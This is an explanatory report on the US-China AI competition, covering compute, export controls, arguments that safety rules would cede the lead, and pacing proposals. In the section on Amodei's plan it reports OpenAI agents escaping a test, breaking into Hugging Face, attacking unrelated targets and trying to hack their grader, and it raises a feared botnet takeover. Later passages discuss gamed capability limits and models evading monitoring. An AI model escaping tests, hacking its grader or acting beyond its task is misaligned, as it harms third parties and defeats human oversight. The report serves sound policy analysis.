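# The US-China AI competition: whether a rival could win by outbuilding or by using less caution and fewer regulations

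## What the two countries are competing over

Almost all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are American or Chinese, and both governments treat AI as a field of strategic competition. The two countries compete over the models, the chips and power supply behind them, and how businesses, armies and state agencies use them. The competition also affects law-making in the United States. When legislators there propose rules for AI developers, or when developers propose to slow down, opponents often reply that China would use the delay to take the lead.

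### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It is a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple calculations. The model's weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly each calculation affects the next. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run and modify the model. The file can be very large. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

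Building such a model takes data, research ideas and compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

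Developers then prepare the base model for use through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, based on human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is right. Much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. Finally, engineers build the model into a product with content filters, web access and other tools, and deploy it to customers or the company's own staff.

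The final training run behind a released model is the best-known use of chips, but it accounts for a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only about a tenth of it on final runs. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Stock-market filings from two much smaller Chinese companies show that final runs also took a minority of their research compute spending, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Testing research ideas takes compute, so a laboratory with more chips can test more of them. A follower that already knows which ideas worked should be able to skip some of this testing and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this expectation but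 Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three companies.

Compute has also shifted from pre-training to post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In that estimate, pre-training falls from 67% of the two companies' compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training rises from about 5% to 55%.

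Running a finished model for users also takes chips, and recent models need more of them per question because they work through long chains of intermediate reasoning before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its chips in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. A developer short of chips can build a first-rate model and still be unable to sell it to everyone who wants it. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

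A developer can get part of the result more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it spreads abilities quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead uses a broader term from cycling, "drafting", for everything a follower saves through distillation, methods the leader has already proved, cheaper training data and leaked ideas.

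### The developers on each side

Epoch AI tracks five leading American developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI. By Epoch AI's median estimates, each used computing power equal to between 0.6 million and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of this hardware from cloud companies.

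China's competitors include large technology companies, chiefly Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (late 2026).

Most of the leading Chinese developers release their best models as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights. The top American models are mostly closed, so customers can use them over the internet but can't download the weights. Publishing the weights brings in little direct revenue, but it lets other organisations run the model on their own chips. Krywko sees this as a practical gain for a company as short of computing capacity as Moonshot.

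It is uncertain how long Chinese developers will keep publishing their models' weights. In May 2026 *2028*, a policy paper by Anthropic, which competes with these developers, described them as apparently moving towards keeping their best models private. Two months later Moonshot published K3's weights, and Alibaba promised to do the same with its next large model. In the autumn Beijing proposed its own export controls on AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, read the proposal as a signal that the government could stop the outflow but had not yet decided to.

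### Three meanings of winning

Politicians and executives who talk about winning the AI race do not all have the same prize in mind.

Some people take winning to mean having the best model. Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and often express the result as a gap in months. The gap is the time since the leading country's best model first reached the current level of the trailing country's best model. Anthropic considers this the most important part of the competition because it expects model capability to drive most of the other consequences.

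Others take winning to mean the widest use of AI, in the economy and in the armed forces. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as "the world runs on the American technology stack". Chinese policy leans toward the same goal, but with Chinese technology. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of what people can. They want AI used in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and the country's military and security agencies have long wanted it too. Under this definition, the country with the best model would not necessarily win. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by putting them to work faster.

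A third prize is to be first to automate AI research, so that AI systems build their successors. If each generation speeds up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, a lead of a few months at the right moment might grow much larger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process was starting to happen across the industry. Some strategists go further and expect whoever gets there first to gain lasting dominance over everyone else. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects this much stronger claim, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors copy.

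A country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. In late November 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But of the 1,845 models that South Korean developers published on the sharing platform Hugging Face between January and August, 49.3% derived from Chinese models and 35.9% from American ones. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported these figures, which came from a Korean think tank, in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. They cover only one kind of use, building and publishing models. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese open-weight models were less popular among large companies than closed frontier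 models.

### How the competition developed

- 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.
- October 2022: The Biden administration imposed broad export controls, which are legal limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT appeared the following month.
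- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. R1 came out on the day President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Sacks cited the model as proof that the order had hamstrung American companies.
- July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers and faster construction of data centres, and discouraged states from regulating AI.
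- July 2026: Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and released its weights ten days later. The model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index at the time.
- September 2026: Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI below the greatest possible speed so that safety work can keep up.

Perceptions of the American lead swung widely between late 2022 and late 2026. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalled that in late 2022 some experts put it at three years or more. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.) After R1, people spoke of months, and in the days after K3, they spoke of weeks. By late November 2026, they were speaking of months again.

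The autumn debate on slowing down had been building before Amodei's essay. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. After the essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. In another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw little difference between the two American camps because they thought both wanted to contain China.

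The US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Chinese advisers have declined to join a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, though he favoured limits on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*.

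### Two routes to a Chinese lead

ChinaTalk describes a common intuition that if the United States slows down, China will continue at about the same speed and overtake it. People who hold this view often fail to distinguish between two different ways China could win.

One way a rival could win is by outbuilding, which means producing more chips and building more power supply and data centres than the other side. American caution has little to do with this route unless American rules hold back construction itself, for example by limiting data centres. If China could build far more compute than the United States, it might overtake the American industry even if that industry had no safety rules. A rule that delays American developers by a few weeks would not change how much China can build.

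China could also win by taking less care, even without an advantage in compute. Its developers would test less, face fewer rules and release sooner, and they would overtake American developers if caution delayed the Americans by more than their lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares an American compute advantage of about ten to one with safety proposals that would raise developers' costs by perhaps 1 or 2%. If both numbers are roughly right, chips matter far more to the outcome than the proposed safety rules do. A long pause by American developers alone could matter much more than those rules.

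Whether China could win by outbuilding depends on these questions:

- How much compute can China make at home, and how much can it buy, smuggle or rent abroad?
- Can abundant electricity make up for weaker and scarcer chips?
- How far can more efficient methods stand in for compute?

Whether it could win by taking less care depends on others:

- How many months do Chinese models trail American ones, and on which measure?
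- How much time do regulation and safety work cost a developer, and do Chinese developers in fact face fewer rules?
- Does a developer that skips safety work gain speed, or lose the time again to unreliable models and security failures?
- How much Chinese progress comes from drafting, and would therefore slow down if American developers did?
- Could a rival that stole an American model's weights overtake with the chips it has?

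## The view that restraint would hand China the lead

Politicians and investors who oppose new AI rules usually make their case in a sentence or two. Pieced together from what several of them have said, the full argument runs like this:

1. The United States leads China by months, not years.
2. An advantage in AI compounds, so a country that falls behind at the wrong moment may never catch up.
3. China will not slow down if the United States does.
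4. Safety rules and deliberate delays cost American developers months.
5. American restraint would therefore lose the lead, and an authoritarian government would set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.

### The argument step by step

Sacks has argued for longer than most that America's lead is short. In June 2025, while still Trump's AI adviser, he called it a "fallacy" that America was far enough ahead to do as it liked, and put the lead at perhaps three to six months, according to CIO Dive. A year later his estimate was six to nine months. "So really, every month counts," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had likewise described DeepSeek's R1 as AI's Sputnik moment, according to 80,000 Hours, referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

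In January 2026, Trump said America was ahead of China in AI "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated the claim half true because experts measured the lead in months. If Trump were right, a delay of a few months would be less of a threat to the American lead.

A lost lead would be permanent if China's advantage compounded; otherwise, American companies could later recover it. An advantage might compound as a country's technology spreads. The White House's AI Action Plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this passage but rejects the argument. An advantage might also compound through recursive self-improvement. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, also a critic, describes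 a belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first will then use it for recursive self-improvement. It is unclear which of the two Trump has in mind when he says "whoever wins AI wins."

Beijing has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Even Amodei, on the other side of the debate, accepts that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Sacks said that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months whatever American laboratories did, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. He therefore did not consider the laboratories' actions the real issue.

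People who warn that regulation would slow the US down sound alike but object to different things. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Sacks warned against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Trump objected to inconsistent rules, writing in a post reported by Quartz that "China will easily catch us" without one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes. None of the three estimated the length of the delay in these remarks, and it could vary greatly. An approval agency might hold up a model for months, while the safety proposals that Astral Codex Ten considered would add little to developers' costs.

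Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan would shut down American open-weight models, in a field where Leavy thinks China already leads. The plan calls for inspectors inside laboratories, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

Vice President JD Vance has said that if America paused for safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The fear is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country behind on AI would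 "fall behind everywhere".

The list above omits a premise the argument needs, that badly controlled AI is no more dangerous than a Chinese lead. Someone who rejected that premise could accept every step and still favour slowing down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed this when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

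### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Trump replied to Amodei's essay within a day. Speaking to reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also suggested that winning the AI race would help to deal with the risks. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the opposition to data centres, according to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* reports that Trump also dismissed the dangers as a "hoax" that day, in a call that Huang took on stage.

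If the dangers are a hoax, there is no reason to slow down, and the argument about losing the lead to China is unnecessary. But the administration hasn't always treated them as one. It was willing to lose some time in June 2026, when it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

Sacks also told the AI companies that if their unreleased models scared them, he supported their decision to slow down, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This fits poorly with his claim that every month counts, since a voluntary delay shortens the lead as much as an equally long one imposed by regulators. Here he objected to new law and to Amodei's motives. He said the proposal looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies seek rules that hold back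 newer rivals.

### Huang's prediction that China would win

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." His reasons were lower energy costs and looser regulation, according to the newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US*. He complained that American states could produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy for companies that used Chinese chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Trump had just decided to keep the ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China.

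Huang softened the remark within hours. In a statement to Axios he put China "nanoseconds behind America" and said it was vital that America win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". A month later he explained himself at length at a Washington think tank, in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). "It was a very good headline," he said, but it had left out the reasoning. He then compared the two countries on what he calls the five layers of AI:

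| Layer | Huang's assessment, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much |
| Chips | America is generations ahead |
| Infrastructure | China builds far faster; an American data centre takes about three years |
| Models | America's best are about six months ahead; China is well ahead on open-source models |
| Applications | China may adopt AI faster, because its public is much more optimistic about it |

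This comparison doesn't include rules for AI developers. Two of China's advantages, energy and construction, would help it win by outbuilding, which safety rules barely affect. By July 2026 Huang saw "zero possibility" of China driving American companies out of business, and he rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint", according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). The November headline is therefore weak support for the argument that restraint loses the race, although Huang does want fewer rules.

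### Selling chips to China or withholding them

Supporters of lighter regulation and faster building in America disagree about whether to sell China the chips. Huang wanted to sell them, and while in office, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. In December 2025, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a chip now two generations behind Nvidia's best. The terms capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers and required independent testing and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

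Huang set out the reasoning in April 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another takes a lot of work. Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, he argues, they will write for chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and their open-weight models will run best on Huawei hardware. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia that adopt the models will then have a reason to buy the hardware too. Huang cites 5G mobile networks as a precedent. He said at CSIS that Huawei, supposedly isolated, had used a home market of a billion phone users to reach the scale it needed to export. He also thinks it is too late to keep dangerous capabilities from China by withholding chips. He says Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands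 of serious software flaws, was trained on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, which China already has.

Supporters of tighter controls argue that each additional chip matters. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. (Anthropic supports the controls but does not share the opposition to safety rules.) Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, argued to Huang that more chips let a country train better models and run more copies of them, and that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He also argued that a compute advantage lets American developers reach a dangerous capability first and prepare before others have it, as had just happened when Anthropic held back Mythos so that American companies could repair their software.

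Patel doubted that selling to China makes it dependent, because China bought Teslas and iPhones and still built strong competitors to both. He added that American developers already run their models on several kinds of chip. Huang replied that people can change their brand of car far more easily than the system they write software for. Patel then asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win the Chinese market if China would do equally well without them. Huang said that buyers take the only option they have when there is nothing better. That explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but it also implies that American chips would leave them better off. When Patel pressed him on this, Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the gain to American technology outweighed the benefit to China.

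He argues that the controls gave Huawei a protected market and sped up the industry they were meant to hold back. 80,000 Hours answers part of this by arguing that, while chips are scarce, a chip withheld from China goes to another buyer, usually an American one, so chipmakers lose few sales. Huawei could still gain in the long run.

The Chinese government's actions are the best evidence so far on dependence on American chips, and they count against Huang's argument. The government restricted imports of the H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, and about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Chinese companies still wanted them, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of that chip family to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. But the Chinese government is trying to avoid depending on American chips, so it will probably build up Huawei whatever the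 US decides.

American policy has since moved towards withholding chips from China. On 16 November the administration, still opposed to most AI regulation, moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had lost his post as chief executive the week before. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Congress should make such limits harder to reverse, because a president bound by law could tell Xi Jinping that the limits were not his to trade away.

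### What the speakers stand to gain

Jensen Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, and he has valued that market at $50 billion (Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped AI policy, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited by 80,000 Hours, though he says that ethics officials approved. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that tighter controls would hold back.

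These interests are a reason to check any figure that only an interested party supplies, such as Huang's claim that Huawei ships "millions" of chips. But they don't show that the argument is wrong, because who profits doesn't affect whether China trails by six months or would keep going during an American pause. Likewise, Anthropic might benefit from safety rules, as Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies, and still be right about the danger.

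### Evidence that could overturn the argument

The length of the lead is the easiest premise to check. If the lead grew much longer than the delays under discussion, American developers could slow down and still stay ahead. Sacks's own estimate of the lead rose between 2025 and 2026, though he could credit light regulation for the increase.

Whether a lead compounds is harder to test in advance. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed with o1 that long chains of reasoning worked. A country that lost the lead could regain it if followers keep catching up that quickly even after AI systems do most of the research. But if the first developer to automate its research pulls steadily away, Sacks's warning about single months will look much stronger.

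China might also slow down, either because Beijing accepts a limit that both sides can verify or because Chinese developers have less to copy when American ones pause. Complying with rules may take just days of paperwork, in which case the objection would apply only to long pauses and to approval schemes like the one Sacks fears.

Huang's argument about chips would be weaker if Chinese developers moved to Huawei even when they could buy from Nvidia. If Huawei, while cut off from American technology, began to export systems that could compete with Nvidia's, that would weaken the argument for controls.

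Hegseth's comparison of risks is the premise that could change fastest. After a serious accident with a poorly controlled American model, even people who accept every other premise would have a reason to prefer a smaller lead.

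## The view that the American lead can pay for caution

Some people who want to slow American AI down agree with Trump that China must not take the lead, but they think American developers could use part of their lead for safety work. If American developers were eight months ahead, they could spend three of those months on safety work and still be five months ahead. Export controls and better protection against theft would allow more time for this work by holding Chinese developers back.

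### Amodei's plan and its limit

Well before his September 2026 essay, Amodei accepted the objection that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed American companies. He raised it himself in an interview with ChinaTalk and called it "absolutely correct", and he was already looking for a way to have safety rules and keep the lead.

In the essay, Amodei gave two reasons for now wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried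 that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Today's models can. If slowing down bought an extra year or two for alignment work, he wrote, it could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

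1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
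3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Kumari reports that agreements with China could range from a ban on certain dangerous uses to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder to agree on, because a country could gain so much by cheating. He wants any agreement to be either verifiable or narrow enough that cheating would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage.

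Without such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's reasons for this limit. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore also wants to restrict sales of chips and chip-making machines, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect model weights from theft. He believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

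Amodei would like a year or two for alignment work, but Sacks estimates the whole American lead at six to nine months. The swarm Amodei fears could arrive within a year, before tighter chip controls have had much effect. Until they do, American developers would have to draw on the lead they already have. A month of delay might shorten that lead by less than a month, though, if Chinese developers also slowed down for lack of new models to copy, as ChinaTalk expects.

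Amodei became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He asked for legislation that would include a 60-to-90-day waiting period, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version, in addition to delaying its next pre-training run.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these measures would delay AI development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. By his median estimates, the 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day period by about two weeks. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. He thinks his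 model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, even the longer waiting period fits within a lead of six to nine months, but none of the measures would cause a delay of anything close to a year.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic argued for a larger American lead in its May policy paper, which describes two possible situations in 2028. In one, the United States has tightened export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When American laboratories release a major advance in 2028, Chinese developers have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for the technology.

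In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese companies also win customers abroad with cheap models that run in data centres with older chips.

Anthropic expects a close race to be worse for safety on both sides. Companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind. A larger American lead would ease that pressure.

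But a larger lead would not require anyone to be careful. American developers also compete with one another, and they could use the extra months to race each other. The two scenarios also leave out the possibility that Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway.

### Measuring the lead in compute

Before the calls for pacing, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a more modest version of the argument. He compared America's compute advantage, which he thought was worth one to two years, with the small burden of safety rules. He thought that selling China advanced chips could reduce that advantage far more than the rules would, and cited an IFP projection in which such sales cut it to about two to one. He therefore argued that people who worry about losing to China should worry about export controls first.

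Alexander also doubted that safety rules would slow America down relative to China. California's SB 53 makes frontier AI developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and the same protection keeps out Chinese spies. Safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments track their location, which would help monitor a future treaty and make smuggling harder. A modest rule that prevented an accident might also spare the industry the much harsher rules that would follow one.

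The laws Alexander had in mind mostly require companies to test their models, publish their safety policies and report dangers. A limit on the speed of research would use up much more of the American lead, so his estimate doesn't show that the United States could adopt one and stay ahead.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's compute, about nine times China's, is a more important advantage than its few months' lead in research. China could wipe out much of the research lead overnight by stealing weights or copying methods, but it couldn't acquire data centres that way. American developers would also keep their data centres under the kind of pacing he has in mind, in which they might cap the compute they spend on research but would go on deploying AI.

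Parrack argues that American labs could then match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety, security and paying customers. Even if Chinese models were just as good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. He also questions whether rushing is faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026.

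Parrack raises some objections to his own argument. China might pool its chips while American companies, which compete with one another, could not. The export controls might also fail, which would shrink the advantage he relies on.

### Agreed limits and how to measure them

A lead over China does not protect a careful American company from its American rivals. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI did not know whether its rivals held themselves to similar standards.

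On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody understood it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

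InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman had said in September that companies should begin without waiting for legislation, and that they would most clearly need official help with international coordination. Common standards would stop the companies that signed up from undercutting one another. But a Chinese developer that stayed out could still exceed the limits, so the American companies would need a lead over it, as they would under Amodei's plan.

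Companies can keep to a common limit only if they measure the same thing. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other tests. Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. On OpenAI's internal test data, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

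Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One is that loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

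| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Developers could also easily game the limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss but not the model. A cap on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

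Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't capture the gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, and he never proposed using it alone.

### How large a lead is enough

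None of these proposals specifies how large a lead the United States must keep. Bauschard asks which capabilities the country should lead in, by how much and for how long. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months comes closest to an answer, but Anthropic presents it as a lead that good policy might secure and did not calculate it from the time that safety research needs. Without a minimum, opponents can call any delay too long, and supporters can keep postponing caution until the lead has grown.

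Lifland thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown it would take to reduce the risk to a very low level. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

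Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but says Amodei does not explain in his essay why he is confident that AI can be built safely.

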